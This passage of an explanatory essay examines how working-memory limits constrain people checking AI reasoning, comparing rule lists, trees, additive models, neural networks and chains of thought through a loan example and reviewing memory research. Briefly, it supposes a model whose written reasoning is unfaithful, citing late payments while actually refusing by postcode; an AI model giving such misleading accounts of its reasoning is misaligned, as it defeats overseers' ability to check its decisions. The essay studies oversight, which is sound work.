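# Human working memory as a limit on inspecting AI reasoning

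## What inspecting a model's reasoning asks of a person

Working memory keeps information available while a person thinks with it. Allen, Baddeley and Hitch's *Awareness as the heart of working memory* describes it as combining what the person has just perceived with what they already know. It can hold only a few items at once, and *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives George Miller's early estimate of about seven and Nelson Cowan's later estimate of about four.

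People run into the limits of working memory whenever they check long reasoning, and AI systems produce a lot of it. A bank's scoring formula may have ten terms, while a large language model has billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and may write pages of text before it answers. How much a person can check depends on whether they are inspecting a formula, parameters or text, and on what they count as checking.

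### One loan decision in six forms

Take an imaginary applicant who earns $40,000 a year, owes $10,000, has made two late payments and has held the same job for three years. A bank uses a model to approve or refuse the loan. The model might be a *rule list*, a series of if-then rules that a person reads in order and in which the first that applies decides:

1. If there are three or more late payments, refuse.
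2. Otherwise, if income is at least $60,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if debts are under $15,000 and the applicant has held the job for at least two years, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

It takes a few seconds to see that this applicant falls through to the rule about debts and job, and gets the loan. It takes longer to work out who else gets a loan under the same rule, because it covers only people with fewer than three late payments and an income below $60,000, and neither condition is written in the rule. The main complaint against rule lists in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) is that to reason about one rule, a reader also has to reason about every rule above it.

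They prefer the *decision set*, whose if-then rules apply independently of their order. The same policy then reads:

- If there are three or more late payments, refuse.
- If there are fewer than three late payments and income is at least $60,000, approve.
- If there are fewer than three late payments, debts are under $15,000 and the applicant has held the job for at least two years, approve.

If no rule covers a person, they are refused by default. The rules are longer, but a reader can consider each one on its own. Two rules in a decision set may apply to the same person and give different verdicts, so Lakkaraju and colleagues' definition includes a tie-breaker. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) describes a simpler variety in which every rule gives the same verdict, so the rules cannot conflict. In its example, a person is a high credit risk if they have fewer than five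 accounts, or if they have at least seven accounts and more than $1,000 of debt.

A *decision tree* is a branching series of tests that ends in a prediction. Here the first test would check late payments, the next income, then debts, then the job. Our applicant goes through all four tests, while someone with three late payments is refused after the first. Trees, lists and sets can all express the same decisions, so the choice between them affects how a reader follows the logic but need not change who gets a loan.

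An *additive model* sums a separate contribution from each input feature. Suppose the bank gives one point for each $10,000 of income and one for each year in the job, subtracts one point for each $5,000 of debt and two for each late payment, and approves any total above zero. The applicant scores 4 + 3 − 2 − 4 = 1 and gets the loan. A feature's contribution can also follow a curve. For income, the reader would look up the curve's height at the applicant's income and add that to the total. Real lenders use models of this kind. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trained its models by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and gave interpretability as a reason.

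In a *neural network*, the same four facts go into many weighted sums at once, and the results feed further sums. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, turned logistic regression and neural networks into worksheets for people who knew only arithmetic. For logistic regression, the person multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and a constant, and puts the total through one formula. For a network, the person repeats the multiplying and adding for every unit, replaces any negative total with zero, and carries the results to the next page, with one page per layer. A sheet for a network with only two inputs has eighteen multiplications. Replacing negative totals with zero obscures the logic more than the length does. A late payment always subtracts two points in the points system, but its effect in a network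 depends on whether the other inputs have already taken a unit's total below zero, so a reader has to look at all the other inputs to learn what a late payment does.

Last, a language model might write a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that comes before its answer. Given the same four facts, it might write that the debts are a quarter of a year's income, that two late payments are a warning sign, that three years in one job suggest steady earnings, and that the bank should on balance approve. This is by far the easiest of the six to read, but it is the only one that is not the calculation that produced the decision. A network produced the text, and how well it reads does not indicate its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what determined the output.

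### Simulatability and the tasks that test it

The rule list has a property usually called *simulatability*, which the large network lacks. Lipton introduces it as the strictest sense of transparency, in which a person can contemplate the entire model at once. In his more practical version, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".

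Lipton treats the practical version of simulatability as an illustration of the strict one. But contemplating a whole model at once takes working memory, while stepping through it in reasonable time mostly takes patience. A person with a pencil could work through a very long sum without ever having all of it in mind. Researchers who test simulatability nearly always test whether people can step through a model, so a model can pass their tests without anyone having grasped it whole.

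Lipton does separate the size of a model from the work that one prediction takes. A decision tree with 1,023 tests, arranged evenly, reaches any answer in ten. Someone who wants to check one applicant's result has an easy job with such a tree, and someone who wants to know the bank's policy has a very hard one. He concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, though he thinks the limits of human cognition narrow the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. (That is still a lot of room. Four orders of magnitude separate a minute from a week.)

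Lipton concludes that no type of model is simple by nature. A long enough rule list or a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules. Even if each rule is simple, a person can't work out the decision by thought alone when there are too many of them. Lipton also distinguishes simulatability from *decomposability*, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive explanation. A points system with 500 rows could be decomposable, since each row would make sense by itself, but few people would want to simulate it.

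Recent work on language models often uses "simulatability" more loosely. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it to mean how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. A network with billions of parameters could do well by that standard if its explanations were good, even if nobody had followed any of its calculations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats this looser property as a special case of faithfulness. Lipton's sense is the relevant one for a person working through a calculation.

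Researchers turn the idea into tasks, and the loan example shows how they differ. In *forward simulation*, the person receives the applicant's details and either the model or an explanation of it, then predicts the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, specify that the person should match the model's output "regardless of the true output". If the points system approves an applicant who will certainly default, the correct response is "approve".

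In *verification*, a person checks whether a proposed output is consistent with the input and the explanation. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) use this task in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* It can take less work than forward simulation, depending on the output. Because the rules in the decision set above never conflict, a person can confirm an approval by finding one approving rule that applies. To confirm a refusal by default, they have to check every rule and find that none applies.

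*Counterfactual simulation* means working out how changed inputs would affect a model's output, and it has two versions. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask what a person would have to change to get a desired output. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, specify the change and ask whether it would alter the verdict on a recommended output. Checking whether an applicant of another race or gender would have received the same decision is a task of the second kind. Refused applicants tend to need the first. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* observes that they may want to strengthen their next application or contest a flawed premise.

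Finding a change is usually harder than testing one, because it involves a search. If our applicant had a third late payment, both the rule list and the points system would refuse the loan. Under the rule list, the only remedy would be fewer late payments, because no amount of income overrides that rule. Under the points system, the total would be −1 and the applicant would need two more points. They could get these with one fewer late payment, $20,000 more income, no debts, two more years in the job, or one more year in the job together with $5,000 less debt. The arithmetic is easy, but a person looking for every remedy has to keep track of which combinations they have already tried.

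Counterfactual simulation sets a standard for what a chain of thought must include. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reproduces instructions that tell the model to include every factor that could matter for predicting its answers to closely similar questions. If the model approved an application but would have refused it had the applicant spent one year in the job instead of three, a chain of thought that never mentions the job fails this standard.

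### Following a calculation, and judging that it is right

None of these tasks requires the person to know whether the bank should make the loan. Narayanan and colleagues call such tasks intrinsic, because the explanation contains all that a person needs. Extrinsic tasks, such as noticing when a system is about to make a mistake, also draw on knowledge of the world. Narayanan and colleagues, like Lage and colleagues, tried to exclude such knowledge by having participants check recommendations of food and medicine for aliens, because nobody could have prior opinions about the aliens' tastes and illnesses.

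This allows clean experiments on how well people follow a model's reasoning, but it leaves out much of an inspector's job. Lipton and Lage et al. both describe a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. Anyone could correctly follow how the model used asthma, but a person had to know something about medicine and how hospitals work to see that it would be dangerous to send asthmatics home on that basis.

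The same split appears in the chain of thought about the loan. A reader can confirm from the page that $10,000 is a quarter of $40,000, but careful reading can't settle whether three years in one job really suggests steady earnings, which depends on facts about employment. Being able to follow the reasoning is therefore at best a necessary condition for a sound check. Being unable to follow it is more informative, because a person who cannot trace how the asthma term enters a prediction has little chance of objecting to it.

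In *Working Memory*, Postle and Oberauer (2020) define the term as the ability to keep information ready for use when the senses are no longer supplying it. A reader can look again at a rule on the page, so they need to hold in mind only what the page does not show: the running total, their place, which rules have already failed, and which number belongs to which unit. Postle and Oberauer call links of this last kind temporary bindings, and give the example of a sentence about a dog chasing a cat, where the reader must keep track of which animal is doing the chasing.

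The number of items on a page is a poor guide to the load on the reader's memory. Using four hundred rules that are in view may load memory less than recalling six at a bedside. Designers build some models to be recalled. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that medicine and criminal justice typically use scoring systems, additive models with small whole-number points, because people can memorise them. A doctor who has memorised the points has to retrieve them while keeping track of the sum, whereas a reader with the sheet in hand only has to keep track of the sum.

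### The ceiling argument

The claim that working memory limits the inspection of AI rests on a short argument:

1. To check a piece of reasoning, a person has to relate its parts to one another.
2. A person can relate only a few parts at once.
3. The reasoning of AI systems has many more parts than that.
4. So beyond some size, unaided checking fails.

"Unaided" here means without notes, software or colleagues. Versions of the argument appear throughout the literature, usually in a sentence or two. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a "cognitive limit" on how complex a model can be while people still understand it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) concludes that systems with millions of interdependent internal values may well be too complex for humans to comprehend. The current version of the argument concerns people who work alongside AI. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes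 researchers who receive more information and more complex relationships than they can "hold and examine at once".

The argument has a gap, because the limit applies to relating parts at once, and much of checking doesn't require that. Someone adding up a points system with 500 rows needs only the running total and the next row at each step. What matters is *relational complexity*, the number of variables a person must consider together to take one mental step. A short calculation can therefore be harder to check than a long one, if it contains a step that relates too many variables for almost anyone to handle. The conclusion follows only if checking AI reasoning includes steps that relate many variables and that nobody can break into smaller ones. Experiments would have to test whether it does, and the answer could well differ between a tree and a chain of thought.

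A ceiling can also arise without such steps. Slack and colleagues expected that everyone would eventually make a mistake in simulating a very large model. If a careful person makes mistakes on one row in a hundred, and the mistakes are independent, they will complete 500 rows without one less than 1% of the time. This limit comes from the length of the task, and double-checking would raise it.

Three replies to the ceiling argument are worth testing. One is that the limit exists but people can raise it with chunks and notes. A *chunk* is a group of elements that a person handles as one unit because long-term memory already links them. A loan officer may see large debts and several late payments as one thing, an overstretched borrower, where a newcomer sees two or three. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect a person's experience to affect which chunks they have, and therefore how large a model they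 will tolerate. Notes help in a similar way by storing intermediate results, as in the neural network worksheets, which give every product its own box.

Another reply is that *decomposition* avoids the limit. This means dividing a judgement into smaller questions, which people check separately, and then combining the answers. One colleague checks the income, another looks into the late payments, and nobody has to keep the whole file in mind. The difficulty is likely to come when somebody has to weigh the answers against each other. If the late payments matter only because the income is unsteady, the person combining the answers must relate two things that were checked separately.

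The remaining reply is that the main obstacle is reading time, missing expertise or text that does not reflect the model's computation, rather than working memory. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) expresses the point about time as an inequality, *H* ≥ *cE*, where *H* is the human effort needed for verification, *E* is the size of the task and *c* is a constant that depends on how far the person trusts the system. Output grows with the task, and a meaningful check has to cover at least some fraction of the output, so effort grows in proportion. The formula does not include working memory, and a reader who could hold a thousand items at once would still have to read the pages. More trust would lower *c*, but the experience needed to learn how much trust a system deserves also grows with the size of the task.

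*Managing Verification Debt* lists expertise and attention alongside cognitive capacity. It adds that even experienced researchers can lose track of which statements came from evidence and which from the AI, a hazard that has little to do with the difficulty of any single step. Unfaithful text is a different problem. If the bank's model refused people because of their postcode but wrote about their late payments, a reader could check every sentence about late payments, find no error, and learn nothing about why the bank turned those people down.

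## How much people can hold and relate at once, and what stretches the limit

Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) gives the best-known estimate of how much people can hold in mind. Miller compared experiments on two different abilities. In some, people heard one tone at a time and had to say which of a known set it was. They rarely made mistakes with a set of four tones but often did with five or more, and they could reliably sort tones into only about six classes, however many tones were used. In other experiments, people heard a list and repeated it back, and most managed about seven items.

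Miller suspected that the match was a coincidence, because the two limits differ in kind. He measured the contents of memory in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10. If memory held a fixed amount of information, people who can repeat seven decimal digits should manage only two or three such words, but about 23 binary digits, which carry one bit each. They actually managed about five words and nine binary digits. Memory for a list therefore depends much more on the number of items, which Miller called chunks, than on how much information each one contains.

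### From seven to four

Adults can repeat about seven random digits, and the later debate was about how they do it. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, quotes emails in which Miller recalled doubting the number seven even while he was preparing the work. He knew that people could report only about the last four items of a running list. He suspected that they reached seven by combining items from the start of the list, which they had rehearsed, with items from the end, which they could still hear in their heads. He kept seven because it matched the results with tones.

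According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, an item lasts 15 to 20 seconds in short-term memory without rehearsal (silent repetition) and indefinitely with it. A person who recalls eight items may be silently repeating five of them while attending to only three. The other way to hold more is to group items. Someone who reads 1-9-4-5 as a year has one thing to remember instead of four.

*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) collects experiments that test how much people can hold without rehearsing or grouping items. Some prevent rehearsal by making people repeat a single word aloud while the list appears. Some show too many items too briefly for anyone to group them, or keep people's attention elsewhere until a cue to recall what they have just heard. Others measure where performance changes suddenly. People counting objects are fast and accurate up to about four,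 and slower and less accurate beyond that. There is also indirect evidence from people who spend six minutes naming every member of a category they can think of, since the names come in bursts of about four.

Across these methods, people held three to five chunks on average, with individuals ranging from two to six. *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, the British Psychological Society's account of a November 2024 meeting, still gives three to five. The figure was contentious when Cowan published it. Several reviewers of his article thought everyone already knew it, while others thought it was wrong. Herbert Simon used to say that Miller had the right idea and the wrong number, but by then he was among those who doubted that there was a clear limit at all.

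Anyone applying Cowan's estimate of four to the inspection of AI also needs to know what he excluded. He left out experiments in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can report what they are holding and then look again. He also left out tasks in which people have to store the intermediate results of their own processing, since those results compete for the same space. Somebody checking a scoring formula can look back at the page and also has to store subtotals. For them, four is an estimate of how much they can carry between one look and the next, including subtotals, rather than a limit on how many terms the formula can have.

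### Slots, a shared resource and swapped values

Psychologists still disagree about what the limit consists of. Suppose somebody glances at six coloured squares and then has to say what colour one of them was. If memory has four slots that each hold one item, they will remember four squares well and the other two not at all, so they will either answer well or guess. If memory is a resource that people spread over everything they see, they will remember all six squares poorly, and a typical answer will be slightly off, such as turquoise for blue.

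Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* describes a test of the slot account by Cowan's team. In their mathematical model, people fill a fixed number of slots and guess at random about everything else. With a single capacity value, the model predicted the results of the various trials very well. This is good evidence that slots can explain such data, but it doesn't rule out a resource that is spread too thin to use at about the same number of items. Cowan's 2015 retrospective treats the question as open, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a growing consensus that attention limits working memory, but no agreement on how to define or measure that attention.

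The dispute probably matters less for checking a calculation than it does in the laboratory, because under both accounts a person who tries to keep eight subtotals in mind will get some of them wrong. Knowing what those errors look like is more useful than settling the dispute, and there is newer evidence about them.

Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and then tested them on one randomly chosen position. People made more errors on longer lists, and when they chose the wrong word, it was nearly always another word from the same list rather than one from outside it. Oberauer concluded that longer lists damage memory for bindings, meaning which word went where, but leave memory for the words themselves intact. He analysed the answers with two models, one assuming that memory is all-or-nothing and the other that it varies continuously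 in strength, so that his conclusion would not depend on which assumption was right.

Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the same data and also found a limit on items. The limit appeared in the experiment that repeated words from a small pool across trials, where people had to know whether they had seen a word on the current list or an earlier one. It mattered much less in the experiment with a large pool and few repeats.

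Reviewing loan files is more like the experiment with the small pool. The same few kinds of facts come up in every file, and a reviewer has to remember that this applicant, not the previous one, had two late payments. A reviewer who mixes them up will still recall a plausible number, so the mistake is hard to notice, whereas one who forgot the number would know to check the file again.

### Relating four variables, and failing at five

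Remembering several facts is different from working out how they relate to one another. If Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, a person who remembers both statements still has to combine them to see that Ann is older than Carl. That step relates three people, so its relational complexity is three. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things in a single decision, most five-year-olds can relate three, and young adults reach their limit at four.

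People may have difficulty both holding relations in mind and combining them. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* argues that people can fail merely because they cannot keep simple relations in mind. But it also reports an earlier finding that suggests combining them is difficult. When researchers changed a reasoning test so that people could deal with each rule separately, even participants with low IQ scores could do it.

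The main evidence for a limit of four comes from *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005). The participants were 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with the kind of data in the experiment. Each saw a bar graph of invented results on an everyday topic and had to complete an unfinished description so that it matched the graph.

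The descriptions concerned statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. One topic was cakes. Suppose people rate fresh cakes above frozen ones by one point if the cakes are chocolate and by three points if they are carrot. The preference for fresh cakes then depends on the flavour, and the size of this two-way interaction is 3 − 1 = 2. Now suppose those ratings were for iced cakes, and that with plain cakes people prefer fresh to frozen by two points whatever the flavour. The two-way interaction is 2 for iced cakes and 2 − 2 = 0 for plain ones, so there is a three-way interaction of 2 − 0 = 2. In a four-way interaction, the size of the three-way interaction would depend on a fourth variable, such as price.

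Every variable had two values, so each additional variable doubled the number of bars needed to show the whole pattern, from four for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way one. More bars would make a problem harder even if relating them were easy. To control for this, Halford and colleagues compared one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had the same number of bars and about as much text. They compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems in the same way.

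Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way problems, and on five-way problems they did no better than chance. Halford reports in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that people working on four-way problems made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Their confidence fell along with their performance.

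The researchers chose interactions because people can't easily divide them into smaller problems. In the cake example, someone could correctly work out the answer for the iced cakes alone, then for the plain ones. The three-way interaction is the difference between those two answers, so to find it, the person has to bring both together while remembering what was compared to get each one. The wording of the descriptions helped somewhat by encouraging people to treat "fresh rather than frozen" as a single preference, but they still reached their limit.

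Thirty people are too few to show how the limit varies across a population, and chance performance by a group does not prove that no member of it could ever succeed. But the participants were experts who read such graphs for a living, so inexperience is a poor explanation for their failure with five variables, and it would be surprising if the general public did better. The experiment is much weaker evidence about other materials. Participants knew how to read the graphs, but the data were invented, on subjects such as cakes, so they had no prior knowledge of the pattern. An engineer who has spent years with one machine may well have a single concept for something that a newcomer would need four variables to describe.

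Halford went further in the university's account and suggested that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. This seems too strong. Mathematicians work with five-dimensional spaces all the time using algebra, which lets them handle a few symbols at each step. The experiment supports a limit on how much people can relate in one step, but it doesn't show how far they can get over many steps.

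Halford's warning about workplaces is more relevant to inspection. When a task involves too many variables, a worker may stop, or may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. A person checking a model could do the same. If the model counts late payments against an applicant only under a certain combination of income, debts and time in the job, the person may settle for "late payments are bad" and take every case that fits as confirmation. Halford's participants became less confident when a problem was beyond them, which suggests that people get some warning, but those participants had no simpler rule that would have seemed to work.

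### Chunks, expertise and what they hide

The limit is on the number of chunks, and people can make their chunks bigger. Someone who knows the abbreviations FBI, CIA and USA can remember FBICIAUSA as three chunks instead of nine letters.

Miller reports an experiment by Sidney Smith that shows how much a deliberate scheme can help. Three binary digits have eight possible combinations, so each can be renamed as an octal digit, from 0 to 7. The sequence 101000100111 then becomes 5047. Smith found that 20 people could repeat about nine binary digits or seven octal digits. He then taught them schemes for grouping binary digits in twos, threes, fours or fives. Five people learned each scheme, studying for five or ten minutes until they said they understood it.

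Everyone's span for binary digits increased, but by less than expected. With groups of three, seven chunks should have held 21 binary digits. Miller attributed the shortfall to the effort of translation, which has to be almost automatic or a person will miss part of the next group while translating the last. Smith then drilled himself on the schemes until they were automatic. His span was 12 renamed digits, and he reached 24 binary digits with groups of two, 36 with groups of three and about 40 with the larger groups.

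Smith was only one determined person, but the contrast with his volunteers matters for anyone who writes explanations of AI systems. A glossary of new terms does not give readers new chunks, so for at least the first few pages they have to remember what the terms mean as well as what the explanation says.

Cowan argues that a new chunk can have only about four parts, because a person has to attend to all of them at once to link them. Once learned, the chunk takes up a single place in working memory and can become part of a larger chunk, so chunks can grow gradually without any obvious limit.

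In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that after a few seconds' look, a chess master could rebuild a position from a real game far better than a beginner could, but that this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Later work by Fernand Gobet and Simon, which Cowan describes, found that experts held about as many chunks as other players, but that their chunks were larger. After years of practice, they could retain a large pattern of pieces as a single unit.

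Experts may also rely on more than chunks. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that people can use well-organised parts of long-term memory to extend working memory, which they called long-term working memory. In Cowan's example, a shopper who has forgotten the last item on a list remembers that it had three fruits, sees apples and bananas in the basket, and asks what the other fruit was likely to be. The shopper can recover the missing fruit from knowledge of the list and of fruit, without having held it in mind. A doctor reading a case history or a loan officer reading a file may be able to recover a detail similarly.

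This kind of skill applies mainly to the material it was developed on. *Mind's Limit Found* mentions a man who had trained himself to repeat up to 80 digits in order but could repeat only about seven words from a list, like anyone else. This suggests that a loan officer's expertise should help with a model that uses debts and late payments as loan officers do, but much less with one whose internal quantities correspond to nothing in lending. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, concludes that AI explanations should match the chunks people already have, such as "pneumonia" or "inflation".

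However, chunking hides how the combined variables relate to each other. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time, a relation among three variables. A driver who reads speed off a dial has only one number to think about, which is enough to obey a speed limit. But the dial doesn't show how the speed would change if the journey took longer. To work that out, the driver has to think about distance and time again, which brings back the extra load.

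A loan officer does the same thing when they see large debts and several late payments as "an overstretched borrower". This leaves enough room in working memory to compare the applicant's finances with income and job history. The chunk is fine for deciding whether the applicant is a risk, but it doesn't help the officer find out whether the model counted the debts twice, because that requires examining the details inside the chunk. Inspectors often need to examine the relations that experienced practitioners have learned to stop thinking about.

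### Tracing a program without notes

None of the experiments described so far involved following a calculation from beginning to end. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) came much closer in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, which studied people working through short computer programs in their heads. This is about the nearest laboratory task to running a model by hand. Each of the four experiments had 15 participants, recruited online, who could read simple Python code and were told not to write anything down.

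In the opening experiment, each person saw ten variables with their values, such as x = 4, for two seconds apiece, and then had to give the value of every variable in a random order. They recalled an average of 6.5 values when the variables had letters for names and 7.2 when the names were ordinary nouns, a difference small enough to be chance. Crichton and colleagues summarise this as about seven. It is nearer to Miller's number than to Cowan's, as one would expect from a task that left people free to rehearse. The average also conceals a wide spread, since five of the 15 people averaged nine or more out of ten with both kinds of name. (They were at home, and the researchers could not see whether everyone obeyed the rule about notes.)

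The next experiment added arithmetic. A person might see x = 3 + 4, type 7, and then see t = x − 1 after the earlier line had disappeared. Every line defined a new variable, and most used earlier variables, so by the last of the 11 lines people had ten values to remember. The program stopped at the first wrong answer. People reached line 7.9 on average, and Crichton and colleagues estimate from this that they could hold about 5.9 variables while calculating.

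Crichton and colleagues go too far in concluding that simple arithmetic does not reduce the capacity for variables. The drop from 6.5 to 5.9 was not statistically significant, but the experiments could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. The groups were small and consisted of different people, and participants reported the values in different ways in the two tasks, as the researchers acknowledge.

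Of 101 wrong answers, 53 were numbers a person would get by mixing up two earlier variables, such as using the value of t where the line called for b. No such swap could produce the other 48, so the researchers counted them as arithmetic mistakes. Arithmetic mistakes tended to come early (median line 3.5) and swaps later (median line 7). This fits Oberauer's finding about words that people remember but put in the wrong place.

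The count of swaps is probably too high, though. The numbers were all small, and by line 8 there were seven earlier values to confuse. An ordinary addition error would therefore quite often match the result of some swap, especially on later lines, where more swaps are possible. The data still give good reason to think that people swap values when they trace a program from memory, but the split of 53 to 48 is not a reliable measure of how often they do.

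### What a visible page changes

Somebody checking a model can usually look back, and Crichton and colleagues' remaining experiments let participants do so too. In one, the whole program was on the screen, but each line was blurred until the participant moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers record what people looked at and when.

In 45% of the trials, people started at the top and worked down, as a computer would. In the other 55%, they started with the last line and looked up the values it needed. Most people stuck to one approach. Those who started at the end went back to each line 1.37 more times on average than those who started at the top, mostly to lines that combined other variables rather than lines that stated a number. In a typical case, a person looked at b = o + s, went to find o, and then had to return to the line for b because they had forgotten the other variable.

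Working backwards from the answer is a natural way to investigate a decision. A refused applicant wants to know why the total was too low, then why the score for debts was so bad. These results suggest that working backwards puts more load on memory than working forwards, because the person has to remember the way back as well as the values. The advantage of working forwards disappeared in the last experiment, which divided the programs into functions (named pieces of code that refer to one another) and showed one at a time. People who didn't start from the final function had no easy way to see what order to read the others in.

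Crichton and colleagues treat the return visits as failures of memory. Some surely were, but people may also look again because looking is easier than remembering. *Regulating Memory Use* points out that laboratory tests tell people to remember as much as they can, whereas in most everyday activities people decide how much to hold in mind. A reader who checks the same row of a table three times may be making sensible use of a limited memory.

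Some people were inaccurate even when they could look back. In the experiment with blurred lines, participants could see any line again with one movement of the mouse, but the researchers dropped three of the 15 because they got fewer than a fifth of the answers right. The programs in the experiment were also tiny compared with much real code. Crichton and colleagues found functions in Python's standard library, a large collection of code in everyday use, that had up to 18 variables in use at the same time.

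Written notes should help more than a visible program does, since a program shows the instructions but not the values the reader has worked out so far. Crichton and colleagues expect that many of their results would have been very different with pen and paper, and they recommend that tools for reading code let people write values beside the lines. They did not test this, but the case for it is strong, because a value on paper does not fade and a label beside it keeps people from mixing it up with another. Koon adds that words, symbols and pictures help people keep their place in a complex task. Cowan mentions an experiment in which people learned to use their fingers to store some of the digits they had to remember.

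Notes and a visible page help less with the problem that Halford and colleagues studied. Their participants had the graph in front of them and did not need to remember any bar heights, yet they were still guessing when an interaction involved five variables. Writing things down would have helped with the arithmetic. Someone could subtract the 32 bars in pairs, write down the 16 differences, subtract those in pairs, and continue until one number was left. Each of the 31 subtractions relates only two numbers, and the final result would show the interaction's size and direction.

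The number would be harder to interpret than to calculate. It describes how a preference changes with one variable, how that change varies with another, and so on through five variables. The person who calculated it would still have to put those relationships together to explain the pattern to anyone else. Similarly, a bank employee could confirm on paper that a model had combined five facts about an applicant correctly without being able to state the bank's policy towards similar applicants.

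## Following rule lists, decision sets and trees

Rules are among the easiest models to check by hand, because the reader rarely has to do any arithmetic. At each rule, they look up the applicant's value for the feature it mentions, compare it with the threshold, and then either stop or move on. Each comparison relates one fact to one number, well within the limit of four variables that Halford and colleagues found. The reader can then forget both and only needs to remember their place in the rules.

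Even following a decision tree takes some effort. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) mention in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* that people new to decision trees learned to mark the current test with the mouse pointer while they looked up the value it required.

### One applicant, or everyone a rule covers

Someone checking the earlier applicant against the bank's rule list stops at the third rule. They don't need to remember why the first two didn't apply, because reaching the third means that neither did.

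A rule list is harder to follow when the reader wants to know which applicants a rule covers than when the reader wants the result for one applicant. To work out who reaches the last rule, "otherwise, refuse", the reader has to go back and reverse the conditions of each earlier rule. These applicants have fewer than three late payments and an income below $60,000. They also failed at least one of the third rule's two conditions, so they have debts of at least $15,000, have been in the job for less than two years, or both. The list states none of this, so the reader has to work it out and hold it all in memory. With a list of ten rules, the reader could have to reverse nine.

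Reversals are probably hard in themselves. Piltaver and colleagues asked people whether a statement matched a decision tree. They took longer and made more errors when the statement was negated than when it was positive. Negation had a greater effect than making the tree larger or the question deeper.

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision sets with rule lists. According to Lage and colleagues, people described the boundaries between decisions faster and more accurately with decision sets. That is good evidence about understanding a policy, but it doesn't show which format is better for predicting one decision. A reader of a rule list can stop at the first rule that applies, but a reader of a decision set has to check every rule if the rules can conflict.

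Decision sets also have to repeat conditions, because each rule has to make sense on its own. The bank's set mentions late payments in all three rules. Whether decision sets are worth using depends partly on how much this repetition slows people down.

### How far down the tree

A decision tree avoids both problems. Each test sends the reader down one branch, and they can ignore the rest of the tree. Someone who wants to know which applicants reach an end point, or leaf, can trace the path back to the top and read off every condition, including those they would have to work out from a rule list.

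Piltaver and colleagues measured what makes trees easier or harder to follow. Their trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, using features like whether the animal has a backbone. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. Each question had a "question depth", the number of tests from the top of the tree to the deepest leaf needed to answer it, which ranged from one to seven. Sixty-nine researchers, university staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia classified animals, and 52 of them went on to finish the whole survey of 98 questions.

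Piltaver and colleagues found that question depth had the largest effect of the structural features they studied. When classifying an animal, people took significantly longer on the deeper question in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated it harder in 16. The number of leaves mattered less, and it made little difference when the answer was near the top of the tree. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction, though only for small trees. Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to large ones.

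They recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top, so that most questions have short answers. This suits everyday use better than inspection. An inspector may have good reason to look first at the unusual cases, which end up at the deepest leaves and take the longest to check.

People classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time, however deep into the tree they had to go. They did worse on questions that involved more of the tree. Accuracy fell to 87.7% when they had to say which features would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which were irrelevant for an animal to end up in a different class. This is the harder kind of counterfactual simulation, in which the reader has to search for the change. Accuracy was 72.8% when people had to look through much of the tree to find what was unusual about a few members of a class, such as birds that cannot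 fly.

Experience also mattered more when people had to find the unusual property. Experts with doctorates in data mining got 89% right, compared with 64% for students. In the classification task, the experts got 99% right, and the students made about three times as many errors, which was still very few. The students could follow a path through the tree well enough to classify animals, but this did not prepare them to read the tree as a description of the animals.

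### Lines, concepts and repetition

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments to find which kinds of complexity in decision sets slow people down. Three were about aliens' food preferences and three were about alien medicine, with the same logical structures in both. For each experiment, they recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 52 to 70 of them. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second.

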